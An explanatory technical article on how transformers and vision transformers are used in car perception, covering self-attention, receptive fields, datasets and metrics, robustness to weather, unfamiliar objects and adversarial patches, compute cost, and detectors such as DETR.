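# Transformers and vision transformers in automotive perception: global context and robustness

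## What must a car's perception system do, and how can it fail?

Automotive perception is the part of a vehicle's software that turns sensor readings, mainly camera images, into a description of where the road runs, what stands or moves on it, and what the signs require. Driver-assistance systems and driverless cars both depend on it. For most of the 2010s, the standard tool was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which builds up its description from small neighbourhoods of the image. Since about 2020, transformers, which came from language processing, have taken over much of the work. Their central operation, self-attention, can relate every part of an image directly to every other part. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and applies self-attention to them.

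The value of a global view of the image for a car depends on how much it improves the detection of road users and the labelling of pixels, and on how it affects reliability in fog, when the road contains an object that appeared in no training image, or when someone has tampered with the scene. Both matter because a model can become more accurate on a clear afternoon in a German city without becoming any safer at night.

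### One camera frame, from lens to planner

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) used test cars with six cameras, each of which captured frames of 1600 by 900 pixels twelve times a second. With three colour values per pixel, one frame is a grid of about 4.3 million numbers, from which the perception system must identify objects such as cars and kerbs.

The simplest task is classification, which assigns one label and a confidence to an image, such as "speed limit 50" for a cropped traffic sign. Detection covers the whole frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as cyclist or van, and a confidence. Boxes work well for countable objects but poorly for the road surface, so segmentation gives every pixel a class instead, which outlines the border between road and pavement.

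All of this describes the flat image, but a car also needs distances in metres to know when to brake. 3D detection therefore represents each object as a box in space, with a position, width, length, height and heading. This is hard with cameras because a small nearby object and a large distant one can cover the same pixels in a single image. Caesar and colleagues compared MonoDIS, a leading camera-only detector of 2019, with PointPillars, which uses lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance directly). Among the objects each detector found, MonoDIS misplaced the centre by 74 cm on average and PointPillars by 52 cm.

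The planner receives this description, predicts where other road users will go and chooses a path, which the control software turns into steering and braking. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, stress that these stages are tightly connected. Perception outputs feed planning and control with little or no human oversight, so a perception error can pass to later stages and grow. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner plans as if the crossing were empty. Some newer systems replace the separate stages with one network that maps images straight to driving commands. This removes the hand-over between stages, but the car still depends just as much on what the network extracts from the image.

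### CNNs, backbones and the receptive field

A convolution slides a small filter, typically a grid of 3 by 3 weights, across the image. At each position it multiplies the nine values under the filter by the nine weights and adds up the results. The weights are the same everywhere, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge on the left of the frame also responds to one on the right. The next layer applies new filters to the output of the previous layer. After many layers, the outputs correspond to wheels, heads or sign faces rather than edges. Training adjusts the weights until the network's predictions fit the labelled examples, so nobody designs the filters by hand.

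Most perception networks have two parts. The backbone turns the image into features, a coarser grid of vectors that describe what is where. Smaller, task-specific heads then compute boxes or pixel labels from those features. Researchers can therefore replace a CNN backbone with a ViT and keep the rest, and much of the research on transformers in driving does this. Driving systems also borrow general-purpose backbones from other fields, such as the CNN ResNet-50, and Lopez Pellicer and colleagues point out that they inherit the known weaknesses along with the strengths. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025) describes a broader move from narrow models, each trained on hand-labelled data for one task, to large backbones pretrained on broad data.

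CNNs differ from transformers most clearly in their receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given output. As Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) note in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a pixel outside the receptive field has no effect on that output. With 3 by 3 filters, one layer covers 3 pixels across, two layers cover 5, and twenty cover 41. To span large parts of the frame, practical CNNs rely on sub-sampling, which multiplies the coverage by keeping only every second position between layers.

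However, the nominal size overstates how much of the image strongly influences the output, because a pixel at the centre of the receptive field reaches the output along many more paths through the layers than a pixel at the edge. Luo and colleagues proved that in a simplified network the influence falls off like a bell curve. For n layers of equally weighted filters k pixels wide, its standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). With twenty layers of 3 by 3 filters, this is 3.7 pixels, so roughly 95% of the influence along each axis comes from the middle 15 of the nominal 41 pixels. Adding layers widens the effective field slowly, since its width grows only with √n, while the nominal width grows with n. Training and sub-sampling both widen the effective field, so a real network does better than this calculation, but it still has to work outwards from the centre.

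Large objects on the road can be hard to identify from a small part of the image. A patch of uniform grey may be tarmac, a concrete wall or the side of a lorry, and the wheels that would identify it as a lorry may be several hundred pixels away. Self-attention can connect the patch to the wheels in a single layer.

### The datasets

Research on road scenes returns to a handful of public image collections, and their limits carry over into its findings.

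- Cityscapes is the usual starting point for segmentation. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, recorded in 50 cities, mostly German, and labelled 5,000 images finely, with 19 classes that count towards the score. They deliberately left out heavy rain and snow.
- ACDC covers the adverse conditions. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, collected 4,006 images in Switzerland, split almost evenly between fog, night, rain and snow, with the same 19 classes.
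- For Indian roads there is IDD, for which Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018), in *IDD*, labelled 10,004 images from in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. Its 34 classes include auto-rickshaws and animals.
- nuScenes consists of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with six cameras, lidar and radar, and 3D boxes around the objects.
- COCO is not a driving dataset. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes with 91 types of object, and general-purpose detectors still report their scores on it.

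*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes versions of Cityscapes with artificial fog or rain added to the original clear-weather images. These versions cost little to make and allow an exact comparison of the same scene with and without the added weather, but the realism of the fog depends on the formula used to generate it.

### How the scores work

Segmentation papers report mIoU, the mean intersection over union. For each class one counts the pixels that the model labelled correctly (true positives, TP), the pixels it wrongly gave to the class (false positives, FP) and the pixels of the class that it missed (false negatives, FN), over the whole test set. Then

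IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

Suppose 1,000 pixels show road, and a model labels 900 pixels as road, 800 of them correctly. It has 800 true positives, 100 false positives and 200 false negatives, so its IoU for road is 800/1,100, or about 73%. Suppose another 50 pixels show pedestrians, and the model labels 40 pixels as pedestrians, 30 of them correctly. Its IoU for pedestrians is 30/60, or 50%. If these were the only classes, the mIoU would be the average of the two, about 61%. Papers usually omit the percent sign.

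mIoU gives pedestrians the same weight as road, although they cover far fewer pixels. Within a class, however, large objects count for more than small ones, so one adult close to the camera can outweigh a dozen children further down the street. Cordts and colleagues warned of this bias when they introduced the benchmark. They halved the resolution of the correct labels and scored them as if they were a model's output. The ordinary IoU hardly changed, but a variant that gives small and large objects equal weight clearly fell. A one-point change in mIoU can therefore hide a good deal about how well a model segments distant road users.

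The standard metric for detection is mean average precision (mAP). To compute it, one ranks a detector's boxes by confidence, measures how precision (the share of boxes that are right) changes as recall (the share of real objects found) rises, and averages the results over the classes. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) is half mAP and half a measure of how accurately the matched boxes give location, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing.

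Many benchmarks count a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box by a certain amount. nuScenes instead requires the centres to lie within a set distance on the ground (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, with the results averaged), because a pedestrian's footprint is so small that a slight misplacement leaves no overlap. Two systems can also match on one nuScenes score and differ on the other. MonoDIS, which uses a camera, and PointPillars, which uses lidar, had nearly equal mAP, at 30.4 and 30.5, but their NDS was 38.4 and 45.3. Much of the gap came from speed estimates. Those from MonoDIS were off by 1.55 metres per second on average, and any error above 1 scores zero for that component.

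### Familiar scenes that look different

All these scores measure how well a model performs on images that resemble its training data. Images outside the laboratory differ from that data, and researchers call this difference a distribution shift.

Fog and darkness are the plainest case, because they change the pixels but not the cars, people and kerbs. When Sakaridis and colleagues ran a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes on their adverse-weather images, it scored 38.0 mIoU. It did fairly well on cars, at 71, but scored 43 on people, 26 on pavements and only 44 on sky, which is normally among the easiest classes. These results are from 2021 and are a poor guide to what a current model would score. Part of the loss is also due to the images themselves. Some regions are unreadable even for people, and the annotators labelled them with the help of the original video and a clear-weather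 picture of the same place. A model can only infer what is in those regions from the rest of the scene, which is one reason to hope that a global view would help.

NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety agency, is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and to warn the driver. The agency counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. According to a Reuters report by Sriram and Shepardson, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path" in many of the crashes the agency reviewed. In a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA (2026) told Tesla that it had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and requested more data. The investigation is still open, and the agency has not yet concluded that there is a defect.

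A change of country can reduce a perception model's accuracy as much as a change of weather. Varma and colleagues trained a CNN on Cityscapes that scored 76 mIoU there but 34 on Indian roads. They counted only the 16 classes that both datasets share, so new classes such as auto-rickshaws do not explain the drop. The score for vegetation fell from 92 to 76, for people from 81 to 30, and for bicycles from 76 to 10. A model trained on the Indian images lost less, scoring 70 on Indian roads and 49 on Cityscapes. Its more varied training data may explain part of this difference, but Cityscapes is also the easier test.

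### Objects that no class covers

A perception system can fail even in good light with a sharp image if the scene contains an object outside its classes, such as a sofa on the motorway. A segmentation network with 19 classes must assign one of them to every pixel, and none of them is "sofa" or "something else". It will label the sofa's pixels as car, wall or, worst of all, road.

The standard scores do not measure this mistake. Cordts and colleagues excluded classes that were too rare, and Sakaridis and colleagues gave objects outside the 19 classes a fall-back label that is ignored in training and evaluation. A model that labels the sofa as open road therefore loses nothing in mIoU. Collecting more data helps only up to a point, because there will always be unusual objects that the data doesn't include. A car also needs out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which signals when an object or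 a whole image is unlike the training data. It needs calibration too, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten.

Driverless cars can also encounter ordinary objects in unusual arrangements. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covers a 2026 recall by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, after some of its vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into the zones. At the end of November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, after robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car can detect a closure sign correctly and still plan a path past it, so cases like these do not by themselves show that perception failed.

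### Inputs crafted by an adversary

Besides natural conditions such as fog, a perception system may face an attacker who searches for the particular change to an image that makes a model fail. For example, a few stickers computed for this purpose and placed on a stop sign can make a network report a different sign, while a human driver notices only some vandalism. A visible pattern like this, confined to part of the image, is called an adversarial patch. An adversarial perturbation is a change spread over the pixels of the image that is usually too small for people to see.

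To compare attacks, researchers set a budget, which usually limits how much each pixel value may change. Cameras usually store brightness in each colour channel on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of at most 8 steps up or down. A value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. On a scale from 0 to 1, this budget is about 0.03, the figure that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues give for the standard attacks. Thick fog changes most pixels by much more than 8 steps but often does less harm, because the direction of the change matters more than its size. Good results in bad weather therefore don't show that a system can resist attacks.

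A robustness test must also specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can calculate how to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and observe the outputs, or computes the perturbation on a different model and hopes it also works on the target. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list success rates of 90 to 99% for the usual multi-step white-box attack at a budget of 0.03, and of 85 to 95% for one black-box method at a larger budget of 0.05. Keeping a model secret is therefore weak protection, at least against someone who can alter the digital image.

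Altering the street is harder because a printed pattern has to work from changing distances and angles and in changing light. In an early study covered in the same review, doctored stop signs fooled a network only within a certain range of positions and did not reliably fool object detectors. Later attacks work better across changes of viewpoint, and the review describes the threat as critical.

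## How does self-attention take in a whole image, and what does it cost?

Self-attention comes from machine translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network that relates every word of a sentence directly to every other word. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer to images with as few changes as possible, using image patches in place of words.

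### From image to tokens

The patches are square, often 16 by 16 pixels, and do not overlap. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 patches. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 768 numbers. The model multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights to produce the patch's token, a vector whose length stays the same through all the layers. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three main models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained, that length is also 768.

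The attention formula does not depend on where a token came from in the image. Shuffling the patches would produce the same output vectors in shuffled order, and a grey patch of road would be indistinguishable from a grey patch of sky. The ViT therefore adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector for its place in the grid. These vectors initially carry no information about the layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, nearby places had similar vectors, as did places in the same row or column.

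A model trained without position embeddings reached 61.4% accuracy in a quick test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 64.2% for a model trained with them. The loss is small, but naming the main object in a photograph depends little on where things are. A detector has to report positions, so it would presumably lose more.

For classification, the model adds one token that belongs to no patch and predicts the class from it after the last layer. Detection and segmentation heads use the patch tokens instead.

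### Queries, keys and values

In each layer, the model multiplies every token by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

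Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where d is the length of a query or key. QKᵀ is a table of scores with one row per query and one column per key, and each score is the dot product of the two vectors. After division by √d, these scores are the logits. The softmax works on one row at a time. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the row's total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then takes the weighted average of the values.

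Suppose the query belongs to a patch that shows the head and shoulders of a pedestrian behind a parked car. To keep the sum short, suppose the image has only two other patches, one showing the pedestrian's feet, visible beneath the car, and one showing a wall. The logits are 2 for the feet, 1 for the query's own patch and 0 for the wall.

- The exponentials are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 11.11.
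- Dividing by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
- Let one number in each value vector stand for evidence of a person: 0.9 for the feet, 0.4 for the head and shoulders, 0 for the wall. The output is 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.4 + 0.09 × 0, or about 0.70.

A patch that was weak evidence by itself is now supported by evidence from another part of the image, however far away. In a real model, single numbers seldom have such a clear meaning, and the weights are spread over hundreds or thousands of patches.

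Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. With d = 64, the logits 2, 1 and 0 come from dot products of 16, 8 and 0. Without the division, the softmax would give the feet 99.97% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that dot products this large leave almost no gradient, the signal training uses to adjust the model's parameters.

A single weighted average also blends everything it collects. Transformers therefore run several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. One head can combine information about the pedestrian's body while another does so for the kerb. ViT-Base has 12 heads with queries and keys of length 64, and a further matrix combines their outputs. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. Attention and this network each add their result to the token instead of replacing it. ViT-Base stacks 12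 such layers, and the largest model, ViT-Huge, has 32.

Cross-attention uses the same formula, but the queries come from one set of vectors and the keys and values from another. In English-to-German translation, it lets the part of the network that generates the German sentence use information from the English one. In driving, the queries may represent possible objects, as in detection transformers, or locations on a top-down map, as in BEV models, while the keys and values come from the image tokens.

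### Convolution covers the distance in steps

A convolution also computes weighted sums, but its weights are fixed after training, whereas attention computes new weights for each image from the contents of its patches. Attention also connects any two patches in one layer. L layers of 3 by 3 filters have a receptive field only 1 + 2L pixels wide, so spanning a 1,600-pixel-wide frame would take 800 layers.

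Sub-sampling reduces the number of layers needed to span the frame. After one halving of the resolution, another 3 by 3 layer adds four pixels to the receptive field instead of two. After five halvings, each layer adds 64 pixels, and 25 layers span the frame. This loses detail, because each position now represents a block of 32 by 32 pixels, which may be larger than a distant pedestrian.

This is the nominal field, and the effective field, the region that noticeably influences the output, can be much smaller. Luo and colleagues also measured the effective field of a CNN for labelling urban street scenes. The network had 16 residual blocks, halved the resolution four times, and had a nominal field 505 pixels across. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after, which is still less than a tenth of the nominal area. The network's skip connections, which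 carry a layer's input past it unchanged, contribute to the gap because they favour short paths from the centre.

Vaswani and colleagues argued that short paths between distant positions make it easier for a network to learn how those positions relate. This is a reason to expect self-attention to help with large or partly hidden objects, but it does not show that a trained ViT uses its long connections.

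### How far trained models actually look

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured the distance over which a ViT combines patches. For each head, they averaged the distance in pixels between the query's patch and every other patch, weighted by attention, over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers of a large ViT, some heads attended mostly to nearby patches, while others spread their attention across the image. In the highest layers, all heads attended over long distances.

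The short-range heads seem to be useful. These ViTs were trained on about 300 million images. When Raghu and colleagues looked at large ViTs trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million, the lower layers had not learned to concentrate on nearby patches, and the models were much less accurate. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViT-Large reached 76.5% on ImageNet after training on ImageNet alone and 87.1% after training on the larger collection first. A CNN doesn't have to learn from data that neighbouring pixels belong together, because its filters are local by design. However, the lack of local heads may not fully explain the ViTs' lower accuracy, because a large model trained on too few images has other problems too.

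Raghu and colleagues also compared effective receptive fields. A ResNet, the standard type of CNN, had highly local fields that grew gradually from layer to layer. The ViT's fields were larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through the network. The patch at a token's own position still had a strong influence, because each layer adds to the token instead of overwriting it.

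A ViT's patch tokens can stay tied to their own positions, which helps detection because a token that mixed information evenly from the whole image could not be used to locate objects. In ViTs that read the class from a separate token, the final patch tokens still resembled the patches at their own positions, at least away from the image's edges. The corresponding ResNet features were much less tied to one place. ViTs trained to classify from the average of all their tokens lost some of this link to position, so it depends on training as well as attention.

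Attention distance is a rough measure, because a head that spread its weight evenly over the whole image would count as global without singling out anything relevant. The measurements also came from general photographs and models with small inputs of around 224 pixels, so they don't show how far a head reaches in a 1,600-pixel street scene or whether it reaches the patches that matter.

### The cost of comparing everything

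With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a nuScenes frame of 1600 by 900 pixels gives about 5,600 tokens. Self-attention scores every query against every key, so one head in one layer computes 5,600², or about 31 million, scores. With 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, ViT-Base computes about 4.5 billion scores per frame. If the tokens from six cameras all attend to each other, each head in each layer computes 1.1 billion scores for 33,600 tokens, six times as many as when the model processes the cameras separately. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of tokens and multiplies the number of scores by sixteen.

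Attention has a second cost, which grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, put the computation for one attention layer, leaving out the softmax, at

4nC² + 2n²C,

for n tokens of length C. The first term covers the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values and combine the heads, and the second covers the pairs. The two are equal when n = 2C, which for ViT-Base means 1,536 tokens. A 224-pixel image has 196, and the pairs make up only about 11% of the total. On the nuScenes frame they make up 78%.

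This helps to explain why, when Dosovitskiy and colleagues timed their models on images of different sizes, the steep growth that theory predicts had barely begun, even for the largest models and images. The result is less reassuring for cars, whose cameras produce images well beyond the size at which comparing pairs of patches starts to dominate the computation.

Shrinking the frames would save most of this, but it would make small objects harder to detect. *GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one detector on COCO photographs at several resolutions. Going from 640 to 1,280 pixels a side raised its mAP on small objects from 36.4 to 42.4 and left its mAP on large objects at about 70. On the road, small objects include pedestrians and cyclists who are still far enough away for the car to brake gently.

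### Cheaper forms of attention

Most transformers for detection and segmentation therefore compute attention between only some pairs of tokens. The Swin Transformer of Liu and colleagues divides the tokens into windows of 7 by 7 and applies attention only inside each window. This changes the second term of the cost from 2n²C to 2 × 49 × nC, which grows in proportion to image size. The next layer shifts the windows by three tokens, so that patches on either side of an old border share a window. At three points in the network, the model merges each group of 2 by 2 tokens into one, so later windows cover more of the image.

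Swin starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so its windows are 28 pixels wide in the first stage and 224 in the last. A 224-pixel window spans the full width of a standard ImageNet input but only a seventh of the width of a nuScenes frame. A pedestrian at the left edge of the frame and a car approaching from the right therefore never share a window, and information can pass between such distant regions only in steps, much as in a CNN.

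SegFormer (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a segmentation model that also works at several resolutions but lets every query attend to the whole frame. It saves computation by using fewer keys and values. Its first stage has one token for every 4 by 4 pixels and condenses each block of 8 by 8 neighbouring tokens into a single key and value. A query at the left edge can still draw on the right edge in one layer, but each key summarises 32 by 32 pixels, so the model loses fine detail at every distance, including close to the query. Later stages have fewer tokens and condense them less.

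Deformable attention reads a handful of exact places instead. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, developed it for DETR, the original detection transformer, which was slow to train and could use only coarse image features. Each query has a reference point in the image and reads a few positions around it. As Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, set out, the output for query q is

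Σₖ A_qk · x(p_q + Δp_qk), for k = 1 to K,

where p_q is the reference point, Δp_qk the offset to the k-th position, x the image features found there, and A_qk a weight. The K weights add up to 1.

The model predicts both the offsets and the weights from the query alone. In ordinary attention, a patch gains weight because its key matches the query, so a relevant patch can receive attention even in an unexpected part of the image. Deformable attention never compares the query with most of the image, and it will miss the wheels of a lorry if none of the offsets land near them. Sampling fewer points saves computation, which lets the model use finer features. Zhu and colleagues reported better results than DETR, especially on small objects, after a tenth of the training epochs (passes through the data).

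The table applies each method to the same 1600 by 900 pixel frame, cut into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which gives 90,000 tokens. The deformable attention row assumes four positions per query.

| Form of attention | What one query reads | Reads per head and layer |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All 90,000 tokens | 8.1 billion |
| Condensed keys (SegFormer's first stage) | About 1,400 summaries of the whole frame | 127 million |
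| Windows (Swin) | The 49 tokens in its window | 4.4 million |
| Deformable | 4 learned positions | 360,000 |

Feng and colleagues drop the softmax. Their backbone, GTR, scans the tokens in sequence and keeps a running summary of fixed size, to which each token adds its key and value while older content fades. Each token's query then reads the summary instead of the individual tokens. Successive layers scan from the left, right, top and bottom, so each token receives context from every side over several layers. Computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the model no longer has a separate weight for each pair of patches.

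Feng and colleagues tested whether those pairwise weights were worth the extra computation by putting ordinary softmax attention back into three of the twelve layers. The mAP on COCO stayed between 55.4 and 55.6, compared with 55.5 without softmax attention, and the running time rose by about 10%. However, the scans already carried information across the whole image, so the experiment does not test whether global context itself matters.

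GTR does less well in their comparison with ECDet, a detector built entirely on softmax attention. Without extra training data, the large ECDet scored 57.0 and the large GTR 55.5, although GTR was faster, taking 1.9 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card compared with ECDet's 2.7. ECDet trained on COCO for 50 epochs and GTR for 30, so the difference in score may not come from the attention.

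### Speed on hardware for cars

The number of operations gives only a rough idea of a model's speed, which also depends on how well the chip suits those operations. Feng and colleagues ran GTR on NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor, a computer built for vehicles. Depending on the size of the model, detection on a single 640 by 640 pixel image took 2.3 to 4.1 milliseconds, and segmentation at 1024 by 1024 took 3.6 to 7.9 milliseconds. A car with many cameras has to process several images at once. Segmenting eight took 37 to 81 milliseconds, and the slowest of these times nearly fills the 83 milliseconds between frames from cameras running at twelve frames a second. These times also depend on custom code for GTR's scans, and Feng and colleagues did not time an ordinary ViT on the same computer.

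*Edge Physical AI Deployment of Vision Transformers on Heterogeneous Edge GPU* (Abdul Majeed, Meribout and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a more conventional transformer, the Swin Transformer, on the Jetson AGX Orin. This embedded board combines a graphics processor with two accelerators designed for CNNs. The accelerators use less energy but cannot run several standard parts of a transformer. They require four-dimensional data, while attention produces three-dimensional data, and they support neither the usual activation function nor layer normalisation, which rescales each token by its own mean and spread. Each unsupported step has to run on the graphics processor instead, which interrupts the accelerator's work.

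Abdul Majeed and colleagues reshaped the data and replaced the unsupported functions with approximations, which lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by about two points. They reached 126 frames per second by spreading frames over the graphics processor and the accelerators. Each frame still took about 24 milliseconds on an accelerator, but the board processes several frames at once. That time is within their limits of 33 milliseconds for real-time video, 50 for city driving and 100 for motorways.

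Perception is only part of the delay before a car reacts, and its share varies widely. In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model that includes small language models, the image backbone took about 400 of the total 540 milliseconds, even on an A100, a data-centre processor not used in cars. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) measured a complete driving model on a vehicle-mounted Orin, where generating the car's planned actions took 1,292 of 1,710 milliseconds. A faster way of generating them cut the total to 870 milliseconds, but the rest, including perception, still took about 420. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly 6 metres in 420 milliseconds and 12 metres in 870.

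## What does global context add to classification, detection and segmentation?

The usual argument for transformers in driving is that they model the whole scene at once. *A Survey of Transformer Architectures for Autonomous Driving* (Chu, Li et al., 2025) lists global context modelling among their advantages over CNNs. Benchmark tables seem to support this, but the top-ranked transformer usually differs from the CNNs below it in size, pretraining, resolution and training time as well as in attention. Experiments are more informative when they remove or restrict the part of a single network that carries information over long distances and measure how far the score falls.

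### Signs and lights

The standard test for sign classification is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Each image shows one sign, cropped from the camera frame with a narrow margin. The sign fills most of the image, so a CNN's receptive field covers all of it after a few layers, and attention has hardly any context to use.

There is also little room for improvement. *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (Haloi, 2015) reports 99.81% accuracy with a CNN. The network's "spatial transformer" layers shift, rotate and rescale the image to compensate for a tilted or off-centre sign, and they do not use self-attention.

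Studies comparing CNNs with vision transformers on traffic signs have conflicting results. *Traffic Sign Recognition Using Local Vision Transformer* (2023) describes an earlier study of seven CNNs and five vision transformers, in which the stronger CNNs beat the transformers and VGG, a simple design from 2014, had the highest accuracy on GTSRB. In another study it covers, a pretrained CNN beat newer transformers, including one that forms its patches by convolution. *Revolutionizing Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that its own transformer beat six CNNs, including VGG. The CNNs in these studies range from MobileNet, with a few million weights, to VGG, with well over a hundred million, so the rankings provide little evidence about the effect of attention.

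For a comparison between models of nearly equal size, we have to turn to general photographs. *Global Context Networks* (2020) tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without a non-local block, a self-attention layer inserted into a CNN. The block raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.2% and increased the number of weights from 25.6 to 27.7 million. A lighter context module placed throughout the network reached 77.5%. The gain was at most one percentage point, on photographs that show far more of an object's surroundings than a cropped sign does.

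Context matters more for deciding what a sign or light applies to. A crop of a traffic light shows that it is red, but only the layout of the junction shows whether it governs the car's own lane. Similarly, a system can read the speed limit for an exit road correctly and still apply it to the wrong road. A classifier that receives only the crop lacks the information to decide, whatever kind of attention it uses, so a part of the system that has the whole frame must do it.

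### Detection without duplicates

A detector does have the whole frame. Before 2020, most detectors proposed many overlapping boxes for each object and then cleaned up with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. In a crowd this can delete a real pedestrian who stands partly behind another. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, introduced DETR, which does without NMS. It works in four steps:

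1. A CNN backbone turns the image into a grid of features with 1/32 of the original width and height.
2. An encoder of six self-attention layers lets every position in this grid exchange information with every other.
3. A decoder, also with six layers, starts from 100 learned vectors, the object queries. In each layer the queries exchange information with one another through self-attention and read the image features through cross-attention.
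4. A small network turns each query into a class and a box, or into "no object".

Training has to teach the queries not to report the same object twice. For each labelled object i and each query j, DETR computes a matching cost,

cost(i, j) = −pⱼ(cᵢ) + L(bᵢ, b̂ⱼ),

where pⱼ(cᵢ) is the probability that query j gives to the object's true class, and L measures the error between the true box and the predicted one. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the pairing with the lowest total cost in which each object gets exactly one query. Suppose two queries place equally good boxes on the only car in the image, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The car goes to the first query, and training pushes the second towards "no object", even though its box was nearly as good.

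Carion and colleagues checked whether this worked by adding NMS back after each decoder layer. NMS helped after the first layer, because the queries had not yet exchanged information. After the last layers, it lowered the score slightly by deleting correct boxes.

The table compares DETR's results on COCO with those of Faster R-CNN, the CNN detector that was long the baseline, and Deformable DETR, the version by Zhu and colleagues. All three use a ResNet-50 backbone and have 40 to 42 million weights. COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels and as large if it covers more than 96 by 96.

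| | Faster R-CNN | DETR | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP, all objects | 42.0 | 42.0 | 43.8 |
| Small objects | 26.6 | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| Medium objects | 45.4 | 45.8 | 47.1 |
| Large objects | 53.4 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| Frames per second | 26 | 28 | 19 |
| Training epochs | 109 | 500 | 50 |

DETR and Faster R-CNN tied overall, but DETR scored nearly eight points higher on large objects and six points lower on small ones. Carion and colleagues thought global attention was the likely reason for the advantage on large objects, and tested this by removing the encoder. In a shorter training run, this reduced mAP from 40.6 to 36.7. The score for large objects fell 6.0 points, to about the level of Faster R-CNN, and the score for small objects fell 3.1 points.

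This is good evidence that exchanging information across the image helps, and helps most with large objects. The size of the effect is less certain. Removing the encoder also removed about 8 million weights, some of which would have been useful for other reasons, so the 3.9-point drop may overstate the effect. It may also understate it, because the decoder could still attend to the entire image. Three encoder layers were enough to recover 3.4 of those points.

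Adding attention to a CNN detector produced smaller gains. In *Global Context Networks*, one non-local block raised the mAP of a ResNet-50 detector on COCO from 37.2 to 38.0, and using lighter context blocks throughout the backbone instead raised it to 39.4. With a much stronger CNN, whose filters could already sample from learned positions, the lighter blocks added 0.8, from 47.1 to 47.9.

### Small and distant objects

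DETR's weakness with small objects is serious for a car, because a pedestrian 60 metres ahead may be only 30 pixels tall. At 1/32 of the original resolution, that pedestrian shares a single token with the background. Carion and colleagues also trained a version with twice the feature resolution, which gave the encoder sixteen times as many token pairs. Average precision on small objects rose only from 20.5 to 22.5, and the speed dropped from 28 to 12 frames per second.

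Global attention was also slow to train. Zhu and colleagues point out that at the start of training each query spreads its weight almost evenly over the image, giving each of N tokens a weight of about 1/N. Training has to concentrate this weight on a few useful places, which in the trained model are often the ends of an object, such as a person's head and feet.

Deformable attention avoids both problems. Its multi-scale form samples feature maps at 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64 of the original resolution. For each query, eight heads each sample four positions on every map, for a total of 128 samples regardless of image size. The 30-pixel pedestrian is about four tokens tall on the finest map, and the query can sample the coarser maps for information about the surroundings.

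Zhu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. With one feature map and one position per head, the detector scored 39.7 overall and 21.2 on small objects. The small-object score rose to 24.1 when they added the other maps, to 24.8 when each head read four positions, and to 26.4 when each query could read from all the maps. The largest of these gains came from finer features rather than from a longer reach. For large objects, the first two steps added almost nothing and the last added 1.7 points.

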